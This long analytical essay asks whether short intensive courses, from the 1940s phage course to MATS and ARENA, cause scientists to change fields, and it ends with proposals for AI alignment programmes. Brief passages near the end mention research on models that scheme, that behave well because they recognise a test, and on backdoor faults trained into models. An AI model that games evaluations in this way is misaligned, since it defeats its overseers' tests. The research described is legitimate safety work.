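In the summer of 2025, researchers tested whether AI helps novices learn laboratory skills, partly out of concern that it might help people acquire skills they could misuse. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks (Active Site, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong,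 Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed all the core tasks. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures of progress, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It had no group with a human instructor, so it cannot show how much better an instructor would have done. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Still, the result fits what happened with the lasers. An examination question describes the fault, but a beginner at the bench has to notice it and know that it is worth mentioning. Someone who does not realise that the length of a wire matters is unlikely to ask about it. An assistant that watched the work through a camera might catch more of these mistakes.

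AI assistants are better suited to programming, because an agent can read all the code, run it and see the error messages. Beginners still need judgement to use this help well, as the employers MATS interviewed had seen with their junior engineers.

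## Did the courses cause scientists to change fields?

People who spend a summer learning a new subject are usually interested in it already, and some would have entered the field another way. The course may therefore not be the reason they change fields, even though an instructor at the bench can teach them things that a manual leaves out.

### Dividing the difference

Let *A* be the share of a course's students who later enter the field, and *N* the share of comparable scientists who enter it without attending. Let *W* be the share of the students who would have entered even if they had stayed at home. Then:

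*A* − *N* = (*A* − *W*) + (*W* − *N*)

The left side is the difference observable in records. The first bracket is the training effect on the people who attended, and the second is the selection effect. Nobody can observe *W* directly.

At least 30 of the first 130 or so phage students became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, so *A* is 23%. Suppose that *N* is 2%, which makes the observed difference 21 percentage points. If *W* is 5%, the course accounts for 18 points and selection for three. If *W* is 15%, the course accounts for only eight points and selection for 13. The number of researchers the course added changes accordingly:

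| Share who would have entered anyway (*W*) | Students who would have entered anyway | Researchers added by the course |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 or 7 | About 23 |
| 10% | 13 | 17 |
| 15% | 19 or 20 | About 10 |
| 20% | 26 | 4 |

The class of 1947 gives a rough idea of which row is most realistic. Three of its fifteen members changed fields, but only Aaron Novick's move clearly started with the course. If a third of the 30 also changed fields because of the course, it added ten researchers, and *W* was about 15%. This is little more than a guess, since it is based on only three people.

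*W* also depends on what other ways there were to learn the techniques. In 1945 very few people knew the phage techniques, so a newcomer who missed the course had few alternatives. By the 1960s a newcomer could follow Mark Adams's manual or join a laboratory run by a former student. Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor would then have had a smaller training effect, even if the students learned just as much.

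### Cut-offs and lotteries

Organisers who score their applicants can estimate the effect of training by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and 55% of those it admits enter the field, compared with 15% of those it turns away. Much of this gap may be due to selection, since someone who scored 95 probably differs a great deal from someone who scored 30. But applicants who scored 69 and 71 are nearly alike, and a different marker might have reversed their order. If 30% of the people just below the cut-off enter the field and 42% of those just above it do, the programme probably raised the chances of applicants near the cut-off by about 12 percentage points.

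This method, known as regression discontinuity, fails if selectors raise their favourites' scores to get them past the cut-off. It also doesn't measure the programme's effect on applicants who scored 95, who may have needed it less. And it requires many applicants, because with 60 people on each side of the cut-off, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so a gap of 12 could easily be chance.

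A lottery is simpler. The organisers remove applicants who are not ready for the course and draw names from the rest. Winners and losers are then alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, such as determination. The losers' outcomes therefore give a good estimate of *W*, free of the selection effect. Organisers who don't want to risk losing their best applicants can admit them directly and draw lots for the remaining places.

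A small course could take decades to enrol enough students to measure its effect on field changes. Showing reliably that a course raised the share entering a field from 15% to 23% would take about 370 people in each group. At 16 students a summer, the size of the first cloning course, reaching that number would take 23 years. The phage course taught little more than 400 students in total, so its effect could barely have been measured this way. Researchers could instead pool results from several courses, or look at outcomes that appear sooner and vary less by chance.

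### Short courses for doctoral students

Feldon and colleagues measured the skills of doctoral students in the life sciences unusually carefully, but their study had neither a lottery nor a cut-off. The students came from 53 American institutions and began their doctorates in autumn 2014. The researchers compared the 48 who had attended a short programme, a type that lasts between two days and eight weeks, with the 246 who had not.

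Each student submitted three research reports or proposals they had written alone, one before the doctorate and one at the end of each of its first two years. Two biologists marked every piece on skills such as framing a hypothesis and choosing controls, without knowing who had written it. The researchers also surveyed the students about their confidence, relations with supervisors and sense of belonging, and checked their publications.

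In the main analysis, only two of the 115 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and both favoured students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six such results, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The programmes most often covered data analysis, programming, experimental design and writing, but attendees were no better at these than the other students.

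Feldon and colleagues had expected this, because people generally remember more when they spread their practice out. In one experiment they cite, students who studied statistics for six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners tend to believe that concentrated practice works better, which may be why short courses get such good reviews. Instructors like short courses too, but one earlier report suggests this is partly because the courses take less of their time and let them meet colleagues.

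The study's main weakness is the small number of students who attended. Comparing 48 people with 246 will usually detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, a fairly large effect for a few days' teaching a year or two earlier. Students or their universities also decided who attended, so if weaker students were more likely to go, their disadvantage could have hidden a real benefit. The researchers adjusted for earlier research experience and some personal characteristics, but not for everything that might matter.

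Word replied on behalf of The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers programming and data skills in workshops of about two days. Word objected that the study treated varied programmes as the same. If 13 of the 48 students had attended programmes about writing, a large improvement in their writing might not show up in the average for all 48. Word also thought that later doctoral training could hide any early advantage. Both objections are reasonable explanations of why the study might have missed a benefit, but neither is evidence that there was one.

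The Carpentries' own evidence is a survey of 530 former participants, 77% of whom felt more confident with the tools they had learned. The share using such tools every day had risen by 14.5 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so participants might have started to program more even without the course. Word agreed that a longer course is better if one is available, but many researchers have no such course or can't spare a term for it. Physicists who wanted to learn about phages in 1945 had the same problem.

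### Boot camps for new doctors

Medical boot camps seem to give the opposite result. *Effects of Postgraduate Medical Education "Boot Camps" on Clinical Skills* (2014) combines 15 North American studies of courses for trainees about to start a new clinical role, mostly in surgery. The courses lasted from four to 160 hours. Trainees practised tasks such as stitching wounds and inserting chest tubes, often on simulators, and most courses gave them feedback.

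Trainees' clinical skills improved by 1.78 standard deviations, so the average trainee after a course would have outperformed about 96% of the trainees before it. Knowledge and confidence rose by similar amounts. In four studies with a comparison group, the difference in skills was larger, at 2.73 standard deviations. But none of the studies used randomly chosen trainees, and 13 of the 15 tested the same people immediately before and after the course.

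The two sets of results are compatible, because the medical studies tested trainees on what they had just practised, while Feldon and colleagues measured general research ability up to two years later. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that they help for up to six months but that the lasting effects are uncertain. A trainee who skips the course will soon be inserting chest tubes at work under a senior doctor's supervision, and will probably catch up.

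Like surgeons, scientists who change fields need to learn techniques, so the medical results are encouraging about what they can learn in a few weeks. Three weeks is long enough to learn to count plaques. A physicist who misses the phage course doesn't get the later training that a surgeon does, so the course's effect might last longer for physicists than for surgeons. Neither study measured whether anyone changed fields.

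### A lottery among economists

The CeMENT workshops in the United States chose participants by lottery. Applicants with similar research interests entered the same draw, so winners and losers worked on similar subjects. The workshops lasted two days and were for women in junior economics posts at research universities. Each participant joined a group of four or five with one or two senior economists, who spent about an hour discussing her work. There were also panels on publishing, grants and promotion.

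Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 applicants to six workshops between 2004 and 2014. Of the 163 women who lost the first draw, 28 applied again and later attended, so simply comparing winners with losers would understate the effect of attending. The researchers therefore used the first draw to estimate that effect. For example, if all winners attend and 17% of losers eventually do too, a nine-point gap between the two groups would imply an effect of about 9 ÷ 0.83 = 11 points.

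Attending raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, from an average of 74%. It raised the chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 points, a large increase given that only 12.6% of the sample had it. Attending had no detectable effect on having tenure at all, partly because participants were less likely to have it at unranked universities. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on tenured and tenure-track jobs could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 22 points.

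Ginther and Na, in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, found that participants had three more co-authors before tenure and published 1.6 more papers. That is a surprisingly large effect for two days, but many of the women stayed in touch for years. The extra co-authors did not account for all the extra papers, so the advice seems to have helped too.

A similar programme in political science, which also assigned places by lottery, was much less successful. *The Effects of a Women's Mentoring Workshop on Career Outcomes* (2026) reports that participants liked the programme and felt they belonged more in the profession two years later, but that it had no other lasting effect. The trial had 191 applicants, and two of its three workshops were online because of the pandemic and a shortage of money, but the in-person workshop also had no measurable effect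 on careers. The economists' results may therefore be partly due to luck, or to features of economics that are hard to copy.

These women were already in their field and learned no new techniques, so the trials can't show whether a course persuades anyone to change subject. They do test the effect of a few days with senior researchers and peers, which intensive courses also offer. The mixed results suggest that organisers should not assume such contact will change careers.

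### Physicians at the National Institutes of Health

A third study, *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019), covers the case closest to a change of field. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could fulfil their military service by doing two or three years of research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By 1971 perhaps 80% of eligible medical graduates were applying, including many who might otherwise never have considered research.

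In 2015 an archivist found boxes of index cards for the unsuccessful applicants, whose records historians had thought were destroyed. Azoulay and colleagues used the cards to trace 3,075 men who had reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended. After their training, 69% of those who attended took research jobs, compared with 46% of the others.

The men who got in had better records, so the researchers estimated each applicant's chance of admission from his publications, medical school and other details. They gave more weight to people whose admission or rejection had been unlikely. A rejected applicant with an 80% chance of getting in counted as five people (1 ÷ 0.2), while one with a 50% chance counted as two. This weighting made the rejected group resemble the whole applicant pool.

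After adjustment for recorded differences, the gap in research jobs shrank from 23 points to 17. If the records captured everything important, training accounted for about three-quarters of the gap and selection for the rest. Participants also published 64% more papers over their careers after the same kind of adjustment, and more than twice as many before it.

If the interviewers noticed promise that does not appear in any record, the true effect is smaller, but Azoulay and colleagues doubt that they noticed much. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize for research on cancer genes, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. In 1979 a medical school in Houston had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interview, and they did as well as their classmates.

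Many of the rejected doctors learned research elsewhere, and participants trained for only about six months longer in total. The study therefore measures the advantage of the NIH over other training. This is also the right comparison for a summer course, because a scientist turned away from Cold Spring Harbor may well find another teacher.

The results show that good training can lead people into research who would not otherwise have gone into it, but the NIH programme lasted at least thirty times as long as the phage course. If its effect grew in proportion to time, three weeks would raise the share in research by half a percentage point, though a few weeks could be enough for someone to discover that they like research. Doctors who stayed three years published about twice as much as those who did not attend, and those who stayed two years published about 50% more, but this may be because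 the NIH kept its best people longer.

### Estimates from AI alignment programmes

AI alignment programmes have mostly asked participants what they would have done otherwise. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 24% of fellows said they might have spent those months on independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% on independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% working on something else at a technology company. Fellows could give more than one answer, so these shares can't be added up. The answers also cover only that winter, and someone who would have spent it at a technology company might still have moved into alignment a year later.

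It is harder to tell whether a course changed someone's whole career. One former fellow told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. AI Safety Camp, which runs small research teams for a few weeks, counts two founders and four employees of Apollo among its former participants. Apollo may have needed both programmes, but adding their claims together would count it twice.

AI Safety Camp commissioned a more thorough estimate from Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy. They looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps and also surveyed participants from every camp. Their methods gave very different answers:

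| Sign that the camp changed somebody's direction | Share |
|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 (21%) |
| The same, excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 replies (17%) |
| The same, if it was pivotal for nobody who did not reply | 4 of about 249 participants (2%) |

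Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10% and were about 70% confident in that range. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each additional researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. They acknowledged that people who attend are already interested in AI safety, so even the eight whose direction seemed to change might have moved without the camp. They also disclosed that two directors of Arb Research had attended, and that these directors and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. Their estimate is still more useful than most because they tracked people who did not answer the survey and tried to exclude those who were already moving into the field.

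Funders rely on similar evidence. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has run larger surveys, and a member of its staff thinks they show that past programmes had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. But a survey of people who stayed in the field leaves out those who attended the same programmes and then left. Successful researchers may also credit a programme with a decision they had already made.

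Employers can judge whether they would have hired someone without the fellowship, which is a narrower question. The hiring managers MATS interviewed in 2025 relied heavily on recommendations. This suggests that a mentor's reference helps, but it doesn't show how many fellows would have got a job without one.

None of these methods uses the most obvious comparison group, rejected applicants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Yet all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and have their contact details. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that some rejected applicants would have been a good fit and missed out only because places were limited, so they would make a suitable comparison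 group.

The choice of cut-off matters when comparing applicants who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed. In summer 2026, about 600 MATS applicants got past a scoring stage. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that, among applicants for experimental work who had passed in the usual way, mentors ranked none of the 14 with the lowest scores. Passing barely changed these people's chances of a fellowship, so a comparison at this cut-off would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effect. MATS also let through more than 100 people with lower scores by other routes.

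A better comparison would use each mentor's ranking to follow the last person who received an offer and the first who did not. With 100 such pairs, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, but combining three intakes of that size would lower this to about 11. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2,200 people who applied that summer had applied before, so some rejected applicants would later get in. Researchers could deal with this as Ginther and colleagues did, by comparing people according to the result of their first application.

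Even a perfect comparison of this kind can overstate what the field gains. Suppose two applicants want the same research job, and the one who gets a fellowship is hired instead of the other. The comparison will show one more researcher among the fellows than among the rejected applicants, but the field has no more researchers than it would have had without the fellowship. This is a serious problem in alignment, where there are few junior posts. It mattered less in early phage research, when a newcomer could work in a biology department without taking anyone's place.

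### Benefits to people outside the class

Comparing participants with other applicants can also make a course look less useful than it is, because a course can help people who never attended. *Molecular Cloning* reached far more people than the course it grew out of. If a rejected applicant had bought the book and used it to clone a gene, that would have made the course's measured effect smaller, even though the course had helped the applicant too. Gert-Jan van Ommen's report on the 1981 course also taught other Dutch biologists, any of whom might have been in a comparison group.

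Instructors also benefit. The synthetic biology course led to a collaboration between Vincent Noireaux and Chase Beisel, which would not appear in any table of what students did next.

Former students go on to teach others, but this can take decades to show up, so a study that stopped at participants' first jobs would miss it. Azoulay and colleagues counted the younger scientists whom each NIH applicant trained and who later won a major type of research grant. Participants trained an average of 0.76 such scientists, and rejected applicants 0.21. Some of this difference comes from selection, but participants still averaged more after adjustment.

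A comparison includes the benefits of certificates and contacts, provided that they help the participants themselves, but it can't separate them from the benefits of what people learned. In MATS's survey of former fellows, almost as many mentioned a stronger CV as better skills. The distinction matters to a funder because a shorter programme might do nearly as well if the main benefit is a reference from a respected scientist, but would probably do worse if participants are learning difficult techniques.

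Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate the effect of learning from that of prestige. They argued that a third year at the NIH would add little prestige, so the higher output of those who stayed suggests that they learned from it. Participants also did more laboratory research and more work linking it to the treatment of patients, which prestige would not explain.

### When selection is useful

The selection effect is a nuisance for a funder who wants to know what the teaching achieved, but an employer may find the selection itself valuable. The head of a genetics laboratory who receives an application from a physicist has little idea whether the applicant will be good at biology, and hiring the wrong person could waste two years' salary.

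Suppose that 20 of 100 physicists would do well in biology, and that a laboratory head will hire only people with at least an even chance of doing well. With no way to tell the physicists apart, the laboratory head hires none. Now suppose that all 100 take a summer course, and its instructors correctly identify 80% of those who would do well and 80% of those who wouldn't. They recommend 16 of the 20 good candidates and, by mistake, 16 of the other 80. Half of the people they recommend will do well, so the laboratory head hires all 32. Even if the course taught the physicists nothing, its recommendations have brought 16 good biologists into the field.

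The example depends on instructors learning something that an application does not reveal, which they plausibly can. Max Delbrück handed the phage course over to Adams, a former student, and had probably learned more about him from working together for three weeks than he would have from an interview. Students also find out whether they like the work.

Scores based on an application seem less informative. MATS compared applicants ranked by at least one mentor with applicants ranked by none. When one applicant is picked at random from each group, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the roughly 600 applicants who reached the last stage, the figure falls to 68%. The scores were also almost unrelated to the results of a practical test that 87 applicants took. But these 87 had already done well in earlier stages, and a score predicts less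 within a group whose members all have high scores.

Programmes have trouble improving on this because, as *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests* explains, selectors learn how the people they admitted turned out but seldom hear about those they rejected. Following up rejected applicants would let programmes measure the training effect and see which good candidates the selectors had missed.

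A programme's mistakes do more harm as employers come to rely on its recommendations. In the example, the instructors fail to recommend four physicists who would have made good biologists. If no laboratory would have hired a physicist without a recommendation, the four lose nothing. But if laboratories that once gave outsiders a trial begin to expect a recommendation from the course, the four will find it harder to change fields than they would have before the course existed.

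## Course designs compared

The table below compares how long the courses last, who teaches them and what students do all day. It omits Cargèse because no comparable figures are available. Applicants per place includes only people who applied in the ordinary way, and shares of time are based on scheduled hours or days.

| Course | Length | Class size | Applicants per place | Time spent doing the method | Taken home | What followed |
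|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage, 1945–47 | 3 weeks | 6–15 | | About half | Standard techniques | At least 30 of the first 130 or so students became recognised in the field |
| Yeast, 1970 | 3 weeks | 10 | | | Yeast techniques | Several students moved to yeast |
| Cloning, 1980 | 3 weeks | 16 | 11 | | Techniques and notes | A manual that sold over 200,000 copies |
| Synthetic biology, 2013–23 | 2 weeks | 16 | | | Techniques and project results | 30% in industrial biotechnology, 11% university faculty |
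| Neurobiology, 2026 | 6 weeks | Up to 14 | | 82% | Project results | |
| Neural Systems and Behavior | 8 weeks | 20 | | | Project results | |
| Computational neuroscience, 1992 | 4 weeks | 23 | 1.6 | | A computer model | |
| Physiology, 2004–12 | 7 weeks | About 28 | | 86% or more | Project results | 44% of those polled had continued work begun there |
| Moore School, 1946 | 8 weeks | 28 | Invitation only | Almost none | Notes | Students helped to start several early computers |
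| Les Houches, 1951 | 8 weeks | 25–35 | 6–8 | | Lecture notes | At least 31 of 93 French students from 1951–57 had university posts by 1963 |
| Varenna, 1958 | 3 weeks | 51 | Almost 2 | | | |
| Santa Fe, 2005–19 | 4 weeks | 43–81 | | | A group project | At least 3 of 43 projects from 2019 seem to have led to journal articles |
| Telluride, 1997 | 3 weeks | 52 | 1.7 | | Prototypes and code | Some teams kept collaborating |
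| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks | 27 | 16 | | Code and a one-week project | 6 of 26 had AI safety jobs, all offered before the course |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 120 | 18 | Nearly all | A research project | 75% of earlier fellows work in AI safety or security |
| PIBBSS, winter 2026–27 | About 3 months | About 20 | | | A research project | |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the designs, because the courses recruited such different people. The alignment programmes are the hardest to get into, and a programme that admits one applicant in 18 will have successful graduates almost regardless of how it teaches them. Time spent on practice isn't enough to rank the designs either. The Moore School offered almost no practice, but its students were experienced engineers and mathematicians.

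### Which features were necessary?

A shared model system helped most when students went on to work on the same problems, as many phage students did. The cloning course did not need a shared organism because its students wanted to use one technique on whatever they already studied.

Active researchers taught on nearly every course, so there is little evidence about how courses work without them. ARENA comes closest to such a course. Its participants learn mostly from prepared exercises and teaching assistants, and they still rated their skills higher at the end of each week. Good researchers are not necessarily good teachers, and the computational neuroscience course at Woods Hole had to look for lecturers who would teach general methods instead of describing their own work.

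Students can learn a technique without doing original research. Randy Schekman, for example, took up yeast after a course of mostly established experiments. Original research is more useful for giving students a question to take home, as happened for many on the Physiology course. The phage course offered both, since students could stay on to do research.

The phage course ran for 14 years before Mark Adams's manual came out, so a course can succeed without a manual. Manuals mainly help people who don't attend. In 1983, *Molecular Cloning* sold more than 2,000 copies for every place on the course.

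Yearly meetings were most useful to people with no colleagues in their new field. The phage meetings continued for 11 years after the last phage course. Biologists who had learned to clone genes needed such meetings less, because they returned to colleagues who worked on the same subjects as before.

Having somewhere to work afterwards seems to have mattered most in helping scientists change fields. Seymour Benzer spent three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor and then four years in other people's laboratories before doing his best-known work. Aaron Novick had a laboratory in Chicago with Leo Szilard, and Maurice Wilkes already ran one in Cambridge. Most people at the Santa Fe school returned to their old departments, and there is little evidence that many of them changed fields.

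### Does isolation help?

Students at Cold Spring Harbor, Woods Hole, Les Houches and Telluride lived near their teachers and away from their usual duties. But the Moore School was in Philadelphia, and MATS and ARENA run in large cities, so a remote site is not essential.

Sociologists have made stronger claims for isolation. Nicholas Mullins, using the phage group as his model, argued in the 1970s that small groups of researchers working together intensely are the main source of scientific change. John Parker and Edward Hackett developed this idea in *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012), on the emotional side of such groups.

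*The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017), a later review, describes research centres that bring together five to fifteen experts from different disciplines for several days. The experts bring existing data. Shared enthusiasm and loyalty to the group help them overcome their reluctance to work with outsiders. As trust grows, they can switch between suggesting ideas freely and criticising them.

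According to the review, these groups achieve in days what takes others months or years. It attributes this finding to a 2008 study by Hackett and others, not to the 2012 paper. Preparation may explain much of the speed, since the members were already experts and had data to analyse. A physicist who has never handled yeast can't save months in the same way, so the finding applies better to project schools than to bench courses.

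Parker (2025) spent fifteen years following the Resilience Alliance, a group whose members study how societies and ecosystems affect each other, and included their meetings on remote islands. In *Case Study and Methods*, Parker draws on five sets of data and explains that the group's leader, the ecologist C. S. Holling, had worked out his methods for creative group work in earlier collaborations. Holling's leadership may therefore have contributed as much as the islands did.

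In *Collapse* (2025), Parker describes how the group struggled to turn from a circle of friends into a formal organisation, split over its future and decided to disband. Parker also influenced the group, because its leaders asked for advice based on the research and acted on it. The book is good evidence of how isolation can work, but there was no similar group that met in a city to compare it with.

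### The 2023 recommendations

*An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* makes 14 recommendations for workshops, boot camps and short courses. Thirty experts from ten countries took part. After online meetings in December 2021, the organisers drafted 19 recommendations, which the experts reduced to 14 over three days at Cold Spring Harbor in May 2022.

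Several of the recommendations would suit the courses in the table. Instructors should find out what students already know and should receive training in teaching. Courses should prepare students to continue learning on their own, and organisers should share a system for assessing results so that people can compare courses.

The recommendations are based on education research and the experts' experience, and nobody had tested the full set. The experts used a version of the Delphi method, in which people normally answer anonymously over several rounds so that they don't defer to a respected colleague. Here they wrote in shared online documents and could see each other's comments, which may have made agreement easier. Most of their experience was in teaching computing and data skills to biologists, so it may not apply to a three-month fellowship.

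The experts warn that people changing fields may need more than a short course, which fits Benzer's career. They also point out that some students do well even when taught badly. MATS and ARENA reject about 94% of applicants, so they probably have many such students and could easily overlook weak teaching.

### Bench courses and apprenticeships in alignment

ARENA resembles a bench course, while MATS and PIBBSS are closer to short apprenticeships. At MATS the apprenticeship often continues well beyond the summer, so for most fellows the first three months are in effect a trial period for a junior research post. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend on the programme. This is plausible, because if three-quarters of fellows stay for another six months, the average extension across all fellows is 4.5 months, after an initial period of just under three.

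Apprentices may see less of their teachers than bench students do. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme that gives fellows at least one hour a week with a mentor. That ten-hour minimum is about as long as one laboratory day on the Woods Hole Neurobiology course. Some mentors offer two or three hours a week, and research managers and other fellows also help, but one biosecurity mentor warns applicants not to expect help with debugging code. Newcomers who can't yet find their own mistakes would do better to take a course like ARENA first. ARENA reports that some of its participants have gone on to MATS.

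### Where the comparison fails

Two phage researchers who tested the same sample could expect their plaque counts to agree, apart from chance variation, but alignment researchers have no equivalent number. Employers told MATS that a safety measure at a leading AI company has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Improving on one test is therefore not enough. Unlike bacteria, a model may also behave well because it has recognised the test.

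Some alignment researchers think they can build better measures. Two MATS mentors want to create a "science of scheming" by measuring how often models try to satisfy their overseers instead of doing what the developers intended. They also propose experiments on "model organisms", AI models deliberately trained to misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley, is instead looking for a mathematical explanation of how neural networks produce their behaviour.

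More than 200 researchers, policymakers and others met in London in March 2026. The summary of the meeting, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes a field moving beyond exploratory research and warns that AI is advancing faster than the standards needed to govern it. Alignment researchers now have many tests but have not agreed on which matter most.

AI companies also replace their models within months, whereas Benzer could still use phage T4 a decade after the group had adopted it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by downloading a public model and keeping it. Every laboratory can then have an identical copy, which biologists cannot ensure with a virus because it mutates. But the older the model gets, the less its behaviour may reveal about the newest ones.

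How much this matters for teaching depends on the kind of researcher the field needs. In the MATS interviews, employers mostly wanted "iterators", who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research, and a course can teach that. But most technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine work. A reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, and its author replied that MATS had not formally checked.

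Companies hire many graduates of alignment courses, whereas much of early phage research took place in universities and public institutes. Company mentors can offer money and a route to a job. MATS fellows with Anthropic mentors often receive further funding, and their projects usually lead to a paper. But the MATS interviews suggest that outsiders cannot learn how to build safety methods into a commercial model, because this work happens only inside the leading companies. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers.

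Earlier courses also trained scientists for industry and government, but an alignment researcher at an AI company is in a more awkward position because the employer may want to release the model whose safety the researcher is questioning.

### Proposals for alignment programmes

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. That timeline favours entry routes that take weeks instead of years. The changes below would all fit into existing programmes, and their costs are rough estimates.

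Programmes could agree on three or four public models and a short list of standard problems, such as finding an induction head or detecting a fault deliberately trained into a model. Newcomers would solve these before starting their own projects, and researchers could report new results on the same models. The agreement on seven phages is the best precedent. Three days of exercises would take 5% of a 12-week fellowship, and somebody would have to update the list every year. Researchers might also neglect problems missing from the list, as the phage group neglected lysogeny.

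Small yearly meetings would help former participants who work alone. A newcomer with a puzzling result may get more help from 30 people who have time to discuss it than from the large alignment conferences that already exist. The first phage meeting had only eight people. At $1,500 per person for travel and accommodation, a three-day meeting for 30 would cost $45,000, a little more than the stipends of two MATS fellows for the winter 2027 programme.

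MATS could reserve 12 of its 120 places for people from distant disciplines and stop marking down their research experience. The Physiology course set a precedent by giving about half its places to people from outside biology and starting with a boot camp. Twelve applicants with more relevant experience would lose their places at MATS, and mentors would have to explain more. Five weeks of preparation for those 12 people would cost about $89,000 in stipends at the current rate.

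Before reserving places for outsiders, MATS could count how many already get in. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants by gender. In summer 2026, 8.3% of the men who applied and 7.0% of the women met the mentors' standard, a difference small enough to be chance. A similar comparison by discipline would show whether outsiders are at a disadvantage.

Mentors could also fill in a standard assessment of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. Employers suggested this in the MATS interviews because they learn little from ordinary academic references. Max Delbrück knew these things about Adams when he handed him the phage course. At an hour per fellow, the assessments would take 120 hours of mentors' time per intake. A poor assessment could do lasting harm, so fellows should be able to see theirs and reply.

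Some employers proposed four-week trials, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into 12 weeks, so mentors would also have to take more people at once to reach that number. Participants would have little time for research, and other employers already find three months too short. Trials might work better for choosing people for longer posts than for hiring them directly.

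The most expensive proposal, which also has the strongest historical support, is for ARENA to offer five of its participants six months of paid research under an experienced supervisor. At the stipend MATS pays during extensions, this would cost about $230,000, plus computing and the supervisors' time. Some of those who leave ARENA without a job might need a place in somebody else's laboratory, like the one Benzer had after the phage course.
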